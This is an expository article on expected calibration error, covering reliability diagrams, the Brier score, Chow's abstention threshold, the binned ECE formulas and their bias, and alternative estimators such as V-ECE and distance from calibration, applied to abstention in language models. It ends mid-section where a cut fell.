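# Expected calibration error and its limits as a guide to abstention in language models

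## Confidence, correctness and the choice to abstain

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's or computer system's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. If a system gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and about 800 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch across all confidence levels in one number, and researchers often report it for language models.

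Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a trustworthy measure of confidence would let a system decline the questions it is likely to get wrong. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, found that current methods typically estimate a model's confidence as accurately as they can, then have the model decline whenever the estimate falls below some threshold. Long before language models existed, meteorologists worked out the first step, and an engineer designing machines to read printed numerals worked out the second.

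### Scores, correctness and perfect calibration

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 interpreted as the probability that an answer is correct. It may come from the probabilities a model computes as it generates text, or the model may write a percentage next to its answer. Calibration is defined the same way in both cases.

Correctness here is binary, meaning a human or automatic grader marks each answer 1 or 0. This works well for multiple-choice questions but is awkward for many other tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical paper on where plausible falsehoods come from, counts an entire open-ended response, such as a biography, as an error if it contains even one falsehood. The paper acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural for such responses.

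Perfect calibration is then the condition

P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p that occurs.

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives a score of 0.6 are correct, as are 95% of those it gives 0.95. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid described the same condition for weather forecasting. Events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 30% should occur 30% of the time in the long run.

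The condition applies to groups of answers, so a single answer with a score of 0.8 can be right or wrong without refuting the score. Dawid counted this as an advantage, because the test requires only the forecasts and a record of what happened. Nobody has to settle what the "true" probability of rain in Denver on a particular Tuesday was, or whether such a probability exists.

Calibration is also always relative to a particular population of queries. Suppose a system assigns a score of 0.8 to every geography and arithmetic answer, and gets all of the geography and 60% of the arithmetic right. On an even mix of the two it is perfectly calibrated, because its average accuracy is 80%. If users stop asking about geography, accuracy at a score of 0.8 drops to 60%, even though the system has not changed.

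Dawid proved that a forecaster whose forecasts obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid regarded this as an embarrassment for the theory of rational belief. It also gives evaluators a good reason to check calibration against outcomes rather than ask the forecaster.

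### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram has confidence on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the share of answers at each confidence level that were correct. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. For example, a model is overconfident if its answers with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. Few answers in a finite test share exactly the same score, so researchers usually group nearby scores into bands and plot one point for each band.

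*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an article from the U.S. Weather Bureau, provides an early set of numbers for such a diagram. It compares 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed.

| Forecast probability of rain | Share of cases in which it rained |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
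| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

The points climb from left to right, so the forecasts carried real information. But in every band except the lowest, the observed share is smaller than the smallest probability in the band, which puts four of the five points below the diagonal wherever exactly the forecasts lay. When these forecasters were at least 80% sure of rain, it rained half the time. (With 85 forecasts spread over five bands, each share rests on about 17 cases on average, so the figures are rough.)

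Brier's remedy was for the forecaster to adjust the scale. This is called recalibration, which means changing confidence scores after the fact so that they match accuracy on data with known answers. Dawid gives the simplest version, in which a listener should treat a forecast of 30% as 20% if it has rained on 20% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%.

It is easy to miss how many answers each point in a reliability diagram represents. A system that scores nearly every answer at 0.75 and a handful at the extremes might produce the same diagram as one whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Brier warns that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts are, since one also has to know how often each probability comes up, and the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 and 1.

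### The Brier score

The same article introduced what is now called the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, coded 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower Brier scores are better. An answer with a confidence score of 0.9 contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Brier's original formula added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2 and its values are double the modern ones.

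Brier had a specific abuse in mind. The verification schemes of the day tempted forecasters to play the system by predicting something other than what they expected, because a different forecast would score better. The squared difference removes the temptation. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the system states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

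The second term does not depend on p, so the system gets its best average score by stating p = q, and overstating or understating its confidence makes that score worse.

The score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, while the actual forecasts scored a better 0.19. By the 1970s, American weather forecasters routinely quoted probabilities, and Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler showing that experienced forecasters were generally well calibrated.

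### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

Abstention is declining to answer. Wen and colleagues distinguish three reasons for it: the query may have no answer, the model may be too unsure of its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Confidence is mainly relevant to the second. A model can be fully confident about someone's home address when there is good reason to withhold it, and better calibration would not help with that decision.

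For the second ground, the standard method is to set a threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a model that produces an answer and a function that scores it. The system gives the answer if the score is at or above a threshold τ and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the answered queries. (The paper uses selective accuracy, which is 1 minus selective risk.) Neither coverage nor selective risk is very informative alone, because a system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer queries.

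A hypothetical, perfectly calibrated system receives 1,000 queries. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 400 answers, 0.8 to 300 and 0.5 to 300, so 380, 240 and 150 of them respectively are right. The table compares three confidence thresholds. Its last three columns give the total payoff if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 9.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Payoff, wrong answer loses 1 | Loses 3 | Loses 9 |
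|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer everything) | 100% | 23% | 540 | 80 | −1,300 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 11.4% | 540 | 380 | −100 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 5% | 360 | 320 | 200 |

No threshold is best in every column. A quiz game and a system that checks drug doses could use the same model with the same confidence scores, but should use different abstention thresholds.

### What a wrong answer costs

The right threshold follows from the payoffs in a couple of lines. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one lose L, and an abstention earn 0. An answer with chance q of being right has an expected payoff of

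q − (1 − q)L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, which rearranges to

q > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, L is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and with L = 9 it is 0.9. The table is consistent with this. At L = 1, the answers scored at 0.5 are exactly at the threshold, and including them leaves the total at 540.

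*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes choosing the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. Tests of language models would state a confidence target t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, so that a model maximises its score by answering only when it is more than t confident. A target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For a target of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Most existing tests have no penalty (L = 0). They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the threshold falls to zero and guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded this way.

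The rule itself goes back to C. K. Chow, whose 1957 paper on character recognition Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow was designing a machine to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and an undetected misreading was usually far worse than a rejection. So Chow gave the machine an additional output, "reject", alongside one for each character, and attached a loss to every kind of outcome. With a single loss for all errors, another for all rejections and a third for all correct readings, the best policy is to reject a character when the probability of its likeliest reading falls below

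(loss from error − loss from rejection) / (loss from error − loss from a correct reading).

Setting the three losses to L, 0 and −1 gives L/(1 + L) again. Chow also proved that a rule of this form has the lowest error rate for any given rejection rate. In current terms, it has the lowest selective risk at each level of coverage.

That proof assumes that Chow's machine has the exact frequency of each character and an exact description of the noise, so it can compute the probability of each reading from all its measurements of the character. Chow admitted that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to get. A language model's confidence score is not guaranteed to be the probability that an answer is correct given all the available information, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration means only that, among all answers with the same score, the fraction that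 are correct equals that score.

That average can hide nearly all the information that a useful threshold depends on. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions people can take at face value. They then give the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, and who is perfectly calibrated but "clearly useless". The invented system above got 770 of its 1,000 answers right. If it had assigned a confidence of 0.77 to every answer, it would still be perfectly calibrated. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it would decline every query and earn nothing, whereas the original scores allowed it to earn 200 points. With a penalty of 3, it would answer everything and earn 80 points instead of 380.

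Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make their calibration score arbitrarily small, so it is the wrong test of expertise. They recommend the Brier score instead. The threshold rule still needs confidence scores that match accuracy, because otherwise a cut-off of 0.9 does not correspond to a loss of 9. This leaves open whether calibration tells a system when to abstain.

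## How expected calibration error is computed

Expected calibration error is the average size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in a reliability diagram. Its definition, for a whole population of queries, is

ECE = E | P(correct | score) − score |.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between each confidence score and the share of answers with that score that are correct, weighted by how often the score occurs. For example, suppose a system gives 60% of its answers a score of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other 40% a score of 0.6 and gets 65% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

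In a finite test, evaluators estimate this average from bins of nearby scores, as they do when they draw a reliability diagram.

### The binned formula

The pooled version comes from Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, a paper on recalibrating classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. (The same three researchers had already defined it in a 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*.) They sorted the predictions into ten bins and computed

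ECE = Σ P(i) · | o(i) − e(i) |,

where P(i) is the share of cases in bin i, e(i) is the mean predicted probability of "yes" in that bin, and o(i) is the share of its cases in which "yes" was true.

This left some details open. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, note that the original paper was ambiguous about how to place the bins and about what to do with more than two classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, settled both points. They used bins of equal width, took the probability that the model gives to its top answer as the score, and compared it with whether that answer was correct. For N answers, with n(b) of them in bin b, their version is

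ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · | acc(b) − conf(b) |.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and put each answer into the bin that contains its score.
2. Average the scores in each bin. This is conf(b).
3. Find the share of answers in each bin that are correct. This is acc(b).
4. Subtract one from the other and drop the sign.
5. Multiply each gap by the share of all answers that fall in its bin, and add up the results.

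Step 2 uses the scores themselves, not the bin's midpoint. If every score between 0.9 and 1 is close to 0.99, comparing accuracy with the midpoint of 0.95 would misstate the gap by about 0.04. Empty bins add nothing to the total.

Papers differ on which bin should hold a score that lies exactly on the boundary between two bins. Guo and colleagues include each bin's upper edge, so with ten bins a score of 0.9 goes in the same bin as scores in the 0.80s. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) includes the lower edge instead, so the same score goes in the bin with scores above 0.9. The choice hardly matters for scores with many decimal places, but it can matter when a language model writes "90%" next to half of its answers.

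### One hundred answers

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and its scores fall into three of ten equal-width bins.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 |
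| All | 100 | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.07 | 0.110 |

The ECE is 0.110. About two-thirds of it comes from the top bin, which has both the most answers and the largest gap.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, rewrite the formula in numbers of answers, so that each bin contributes the absolute difference between its number of correct answers and the sum of its scores. The scores in the top bin add up to 47.5, but only 40 answers are correct, a difference of 7.5. The middle bin has 1.5 fewer correct answers than its scores imply, and the lowest bin has 2 more. The absolute differences add up to 11 answers out of 100.

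Two other summaries use the same gaps. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps. Here that average is 0.014, and its square root is 0.118. The maximum error is the largest gap, 0.15.

If all 100 answers go into a single bin, mean confidence is 0.74, accuracy is 0.67, and ECE is 0.07. The answers and scores haven't changed, but ECE is lower because underconfidence at the bottom of the scale cancels part of the overconfidence at the top.

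### Why the measures come out in this order

The single-bin figure is a floor for every other choice of bins. Write w(b) for the share of answers in a bin and g(b) for its gap with the sign kept. The weighted sum of the signed gaps is overall accuracy minus mean confidence, and the size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes:

| accuracy − mean confidence | = | Σ w(b) g(b) | ≤ Σ w(b) | g(b) | = ECE.

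If a model is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, its ECE on those answers is at least 0.20, however the evaluator drew the bins. If a paper reports a lower ECE alongside those numbers, either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different data.

The two sides are equal when all the gaps have the same sign. For the same reason, merging bins leaves ECE unchanged if their gaps have the same sign and lowers it if they do not. In the example, two equal-width bins, split at 0.5, merge the two overconfident groups and leave ECE at 0.110. Two bins of 50 answers each merge the middle group with the lowest one instead. Together, these two groups have a mean confidence of 0.53 and an accuracy of 0.54, so they appear almost perfectly calibrated, and ECE drops to 0.080.

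Cancellation can happen inside any bin, however narrow. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, with enough data, binned ECE equals the population value only if the gaps within each bin never change sign. Otherwise it is too low. (With few answers per bin, chance differences between confidence and accuracy can push the estimate up instead.)

Root-mean-square error is never below ECE when both use the same bins, because the average of the squared gaps equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap sizes, and a variance cannot be negative. In the example, 0.0140 = 0.0121 + 0.0019. The two measures are equal only if every occupied bin has a gap of the same size, so a root-mean-square error far above the ECE suggests that the miscalibration is concentrated in a few bins. Neither measure can exceed the largest gap, so the full order in the example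 is 0.07, 0.110, 0.118, 0.15.

### Variants and their uses

**Equal-width and equal-count bins.** Equal-width bins are easy to read and stay the same from one model to the next, but they can leave most bins nearly empty. When Gupta and Ramdas sorted an image classifier's scores into ten equal-width bins, nearly 92% of the test images landed in the top bin, so the ECE mostly reflected that bin. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, which gives more detail where scores are crowded. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of a screening model for tissue images, used 15 equal-count bins because equal-width binning left the high-confidence bins empty. However, equal-count bins become wide where scores are sparse, which makes the cancellation described above more likely.

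**Root-mean-square error** averages the squared gaps and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. In the example, the top bin supplies 68% of the ECE but 80% of the average squared gap. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, chose this version because extremely poorly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm in practice. Some papers, including *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026), leave out the square root. The example system then scores 0.014, which would look excellent if mistaken for an ordinary ECE.

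Naeini and colleagues introduced **maximum error** alongside ECE, and Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses in which the worst case matters more than the average. It ignores how many answers a bin holds, so a bin with two or three answers can decide the result. When Guo and colleagues recalibrated a small image network with the method from the 2015 paper, its ECE fell from 3.02% to 1.59%, but its maximum error rose from 8% to 82%, probably because of a nearly empty bin. They warn that the measure seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and suits small test sets poorly.

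Top-label error computes the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each predicted class before averaging, whereas ordinary ECE pools all answers with similar confidence scores. Gupta and Ramdas give the example of a system that tells half its patients they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with a confidence of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second 100% of the time. Average accuracy is 60%, so ECE is zero, even though 0.6 is far from the accuracy of either diagnosis. Top-label error is 0.4. On real image classifiers, Gupta and Ramdas often found top-label error to be two to three times the ordinary ECE. Some earlier papers use "top-label ECE" to mean ordinary ECE.

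**Classwise error** also covers the probabilities that a model gives to answers it did not choose. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no forecast, computes a binned error for each and averages over the classes. Nixon and colleagues give the example of a physician who cares about the second or third most likely disease as well as the first. With hundreds of classes, nearly all of these probabilities are close to zero, and they can outweigh the few that matter. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a small cut-off such as 0.01. A language model writing free text usually has no fixed list of classes, so neither of the class-based measures applies directly.

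ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but not their direction. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which uses ECE to evaluate language models, notes that a value above zero can be a mixture of over- and underconfidence. Keeping the sign of the gap in each bin shows which scores to lower and which to raise. The average of the signed gaps, −0.07 in the example, shows only the net tendency, and it can be zero even when there are large errors in both directions. Errors can also cancel out when datasets are pooled. The oral cancer study computed calibration separately for each held-out group of images and then averaged the results, because pooling groups with different rates of cancer would have let over- and underestimates offset each other.

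### How ECE became the standard measure

Naeini and colleagues used the measure to compare recalibration methods for fairly simple classifiers. It spread after Guo and colleagues used it as their "primary empirical metric" for deep neural networks in 2017. A 2005 study had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that the newer networks, though much more accurate, were overconfident.

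Guo and colleagues' main example compares two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer ResNet misclassified only 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.53%, or 0.165 on the scale used above. Since ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, the ResNet's average confidence was at most 88.7%, compared with its accuracy of 72.2%.

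Guo and colleagues found that ECE was typically between 4% and 10% across the image and text datasets they tried. The two clear exceptions were house numbers photographed from the street and Reuters news articles, where ECE was below 1%. The networks made very few errors on both tasks, and the researchers note that the ratio of ECE to error rate was about the same as on the other datasets.

Guo and colleagues then varied the networks one feature at a time. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE. ECE was also higher in networks trained with batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, or with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They did not claim to have shown causes, but they offered a plausible mechanism. A network's training score improves when it puts a higher probability on the right label. Once it classifies nearly all its training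 examples correctly, it can still improve that score by becoming more confident, and the confidence carries over to new examples, where it is not always right. In one training run, the probabilities on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

The paper also offered a simple one-parameter correction, temperature scaling, which reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%. The combination of a measurable problem and a fix that clearly reduced it was attractive, and many papers on recalibration followed. By 2019, Nixon and colleagues described ECE as the default choice in industry and research. Fifteen equal-width bins, the setting in Guo and colleagues' tables, became the usual choice, and in 2026 Chatterjee and Barber still called ECE perhaps the most widely used measure of calibration.

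The finding about networks has held up less well than the measure. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested newer image classifiers and found that the most recent were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets rely on. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, and they concluded that architecture matters a great deal. Bigger, more accurate image classifiers tended to be more overconfident in 2017, but this should not be assumed of other models without checking.

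### What a value of 0.11 means

An ECE of 0.11 means that the gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy averaged 11 percentage points, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. It is not the error rate, which was 33% in the example. It also does not mean that a typical score was off by 0.11, since the gaps in the three bins were 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10.

An overconfident system and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. If both get 67% of their answers right, a system that scores every answer at 0.78 has an ECE of 0.11, and so does one that scores every answer at 0.56.

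ECE also treats equal gaps as equally serious at every confidence level. Martin-Maroto and colleagues object to this, comparing a gap of 0.05 at confidence levels of 0.55 and 0.95. If the system is overconfident, the error rate at 0.55 is 50% instead of the implied 45%, which few users would notice. At 0.95 it is 10% instead of 5%, so errors are twice as common as implied. They propose dividing the actual error rate by the implied one and averaging that ratio over all answers, so that perfect calibration gives 1. If every answer in the binned example had exactly its bin's mean score, the ratios would be 4.0, 1.1 and 0.8 from the top bin down, and the average would be about 2.5. They also prove that ECE on a test of N answers can be below 1/N even when the system was almost certain of an answer that was wrong. In a test of 10,000 answers, one such error may add no more than 0.0001.

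For abstention, the location of the gaps can matter more than their average size. With the earlier penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, and so a threshold of 0.9, the example system answers its top 50 questions and gets 40 right and 10 wrong, for a total of −50 points. It would have done better to decline every question. A second system could have the same confidence scores and be right on 95% of its top 50 answers, but have confidence that is off by 0.22 in each of the two lower bins. Its ECE would also be 0.11, but it would get 25 points on average, because it would decline all the questions in those two bins.

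## How far a measured calibration error can be trusted

An ECE computed from a test set can be too high because of chance differences between confidence and accuracy, or too low because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each bin, which makes the chance differences larger.

### Noise inflates the estimate

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 20 answers a score of 0.8. On average 16 of them are right. In a particular test it might be 14 or 18, and ECE counts either result as a gap of 0.1, because the formula drops the sign. For n answers with a score of p, the expected gap is approximately

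√(2p(1 − p) / (πn)).

At a score of 0.8 this is about 0.07 for 20 answers and 0.007 for 2,000.

The table applies the formula to a whole test of a perfectly calibrated system. The system's scores are all close to 0.8, and each bin holds the same number of answers. Its true ECE is zero, so any error the table shows is due to noise.

| Answers in the test | Expected ECE, 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
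|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.041 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 3,000 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| 30,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Noise adds less to the measured error when a system's confidence differs from its true accuracy. If answers scored at 0.8 are right 70% of the time, the true gap is 0.10, and the gap measured on 20 answers averages about 0.115. Noise adds 0.015 here, compared with 0.07 for the perfectly calibrated system. Small tests therefore make bad systems look closer to good ones than they are. The true difference between these two systems is 0.10, but the expected measured difference is only about 0.045.

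Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias under realistic conditions. For each of ten image classifiers, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidence scores and another to its accuracy at each score, then drew artificial test sets from the two curves. The true calibration error can be calculated from the curves, so the bias is the average estimate minus that value.

In further simulations with 200 answers and equal-width bins, an estimate of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or of 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. With 5,000 answers, a perfectly calibrated system could still appear to be off by 2%. (These figures are for the root-mean-square version of ECE.)

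Bins with equal counts consistently gave less bias than bins of equal width. The equal-width bins left too few images in the lower bins to estimate accuracy well. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set, but it also depended on the scores and on the true accuracy curve, which an evaluator does not know.

The bias can change practical decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE with 15 bins to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten networks. Their choice matched the best method according to the fitted curves for only three networks.

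### Wide bins hide errors that cancel

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that for any set of bins and any model whose scores vary continuously, there is a population of queries for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In the paper's construction, the model is underconfident for half of each bin and overconfident for the other half, and the two errors cancel when averaged over the bin.

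That population is contrived, but they also found hidden error in an ordinary image classifier. They recalibrated a network that was right on 64.3% of ImageNet photographs, then measured its error on 25,000 others using different numbers of equal-count bins. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that. Noise can also make the measured error rise as bins get finer, so a rise is evidence of hidden error only in a large test. The rise here was statistically significant.

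Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the errors from binning and from noise. They assume that accuracy changes by at most L times the change in score. With B equal-width bins and n answers, the binning error is then at most (1 + L)/B on average, and the noise error is at most √(2B ln 2 / n). Adding bins lowers the first bound but raises the second. Their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n, and it then shrinks in inverse proportion to that cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many answers.

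The rates are more useful than the bounds themselves. With L = 1, 1,000 answers and 23 bins, which is close to the best number of bins, the bound allows a total bias of about 0.27, far more than seems typical from the simulations. Futami and Fujisawa also point out that binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, even on average. An evaluator who reports 0.03 therefore cannot claim, without further argument, that the true value is at least or at most 0.03.

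### The true value can jump

ECE also has a problem that unlimited data would not fix. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two equally common inputs. Suppose a system always answers question A wrongly and question B correctly, and gives both answers a score of 0.5. Half of the answers with that score are right, so ECE is zero.

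If the score for A now falls to 0.499 and the score for B rises to 0.501, each score belongs to a single question. Answers scored at 0.499 are never right and answers scored at 0.501 always are, so both gaps are 0.499. ECE therefore rises from 0, which is perfect calibration, to 0.499, although no user would notice the change in the scores.

Binning does not fix this, because the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With an odd number of equal-width bins, such as 15, both scores fall in the middle bin and binned ECE is zero. With an even number, such as 16, a boundary at 0.5 separates the scores and binned ECE is 0.499.

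The jump can also occur with more than two questions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example with a continuous range of inputs, where the correct label is 1 for the middle half of the range and 0 for the rest. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but tilting it very slightly, so that every input gets its own score, raises ECE from 0 to exactly 0.5.

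The literal ECE can be large on an ordinary benchmark even for a system that few people would call badly calibrated. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same question, every answer has a distinct score close to 0.8, and 80% of the answers are right. If the benchmark is the whole population, every score has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, so the literal ECE is about 0.32. People usually judge calibration by the accuracy among answers with *similar* scores, but the definition of ECE does not specify how similar the scores must be.

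### No estimator works for every population

Chatterjee and Barber state an impossibility result for squared ECE, the average squared gap without the square root. Suppose the scores that a system can give fill some interval around a value c, however narrow. Then for every estimator and every sample size n,

largest possible | average estimate − true squared ECE | ≥ c(1 − c) / 2,

where "largest possible" is over all populations of queries and outcomes. The right-hand side does not contain n, so collecting more data does not remove the problem. For c = 0.5 it is 0.125, which is the squared error of a system whose gaps are all about 0.35.

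The proof compares two populations that no realistic test can tell apart. In the first, the scores are all close to c and the system is perfectly calibrated, so squared ECE is zero. The second consists of a huge number M of cases drawn from the first, with their outcomes permanently fixed. Each score in the second population belongs to a single case with a fixed outcome, so its accuracy is 0 or 1, and squared ECE is about c(1 − c).

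A sample from the second population looks different from a sample from the first only if the same case appears twice. With 10,000 answers drawn from a list of a trillion, the chance of that is at most 1 in 20,000. The estimator must therefore give nearly the same average result for both populations, and for at least one of them it is wrong by about half the difference between their true calibration errors.

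This rules out a guarantee that covers every population, but it doesn't mean estimates are usually far off. Populations in which accuracy jumps between 0 and 1 with the tenth decimal place of the score seem unlikely to matter much in practice, and assuming that accuracy changes smoothly excludes them. The condition about the interval also matters, because if a system only ever gives scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, an evaluator can measure accuracy at each one directly. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes that ECE is straightforward to work with in that case.

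Some researchers have responded by looking for better estimates of ECE, and others by replacing it with a measure that varies continuously.

### Subtracting the noise

The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, removes the noise from each bin's squared gap. On average, the squared gap in a bin of n answers equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the measured accuracy. The estimator subtracts an estimate of that variance:

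(acc − conf)² − acc(1 − acc) / (n − 1).

Suppose 14 of 20 answers with a score of 0.8 are right. The squared gap between score and accuracy is 0.010 and the correction is 0.011, which leaves −0.001, so noise alone could easily explain the gap. If 1,400 of 2,000 are right, the correction is only 0.0001 and nearly all of the squared gap remains. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers the corrected estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the uncorrected estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins.

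The correction is designed for squared gaps, so it does not apply directly to ordinary ECE. The corrected estimate can also be negative, which is awkward to report, and it still misses errors that cancel inside a bin.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It assumes that more confident answers are at least as accurate as less confident ones, so it uses too few bins for systems where this is false. In their simulations of the ten networks, its average absolute bias was about 31% lower than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated systems. Both worked best with equal-count bins, and both were better than the usual formula.

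### Choosing the sign on other data

There is another way to write ECE that makes the source of the noise clearer. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let s be its score, and let w be a rule that assigns +1 or −1 to each score. Then

ECE = the largest value of E[ w(s) · (y − s) ] over all rules w.

The best rule assigns +1 wherever the system is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. Binned ECE uses one sign for each bin, chosen from the same answers that are then averaged, so the bin's contribution is positive whichever way chance has shifted its average.

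Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid this by choosing the signs on separate data. They split the test set into five parts, fit a recalibration model on four of them, and use it to decide whether each score in the held-out part should go up or down. That decision gives the sign, and the estimate for the held-out part is the average of sign × (y − s). They repeat this for each part and average the results.

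If the system is perfectly calibrated, the signs do not matter, because y − s averages zero at every score. If it is miscalibrated, a wrong sign can only lower the expected result. So V-ECE is, on average, a lower bound on true ECE, whatever recalibration model it uses. The recalibration model does not need to predict accuracy well, as long as it gets the direction of the miscalibration right. The calculation can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

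To compare estimators against a known true ECE, Berta and colleagues took the scores of 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data, used a separate model to learn a realistic accuracy for each score, and drew new outcomes from those accuracies. Most estimators that used the same answers for fitting and measuring were too high in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. The standard version of V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true ECE.

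For ordinary ECE, the standard V-ECE was statistically tied with the simpler method of using 15 equal-count bins, and binned estimators were better at ranking the models for a given dataset. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, and every estimator is least accurate for well-calibrated classifiers.

V-ECE is therefore biased, but in a known direction. The bound holds only on average, so a single test can still overestimate the calibration error. Replacing negative results with zero, as the benchmark did, also raises the average slightly. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting.

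### Measuring the distance to a calibrated system

Błasiok and colleagues replace ECE with the distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the scores that would make the system perfectly calibrated:

distance = the smallest value of E| s − s′ |, over all perfectly calibrated scores s′.

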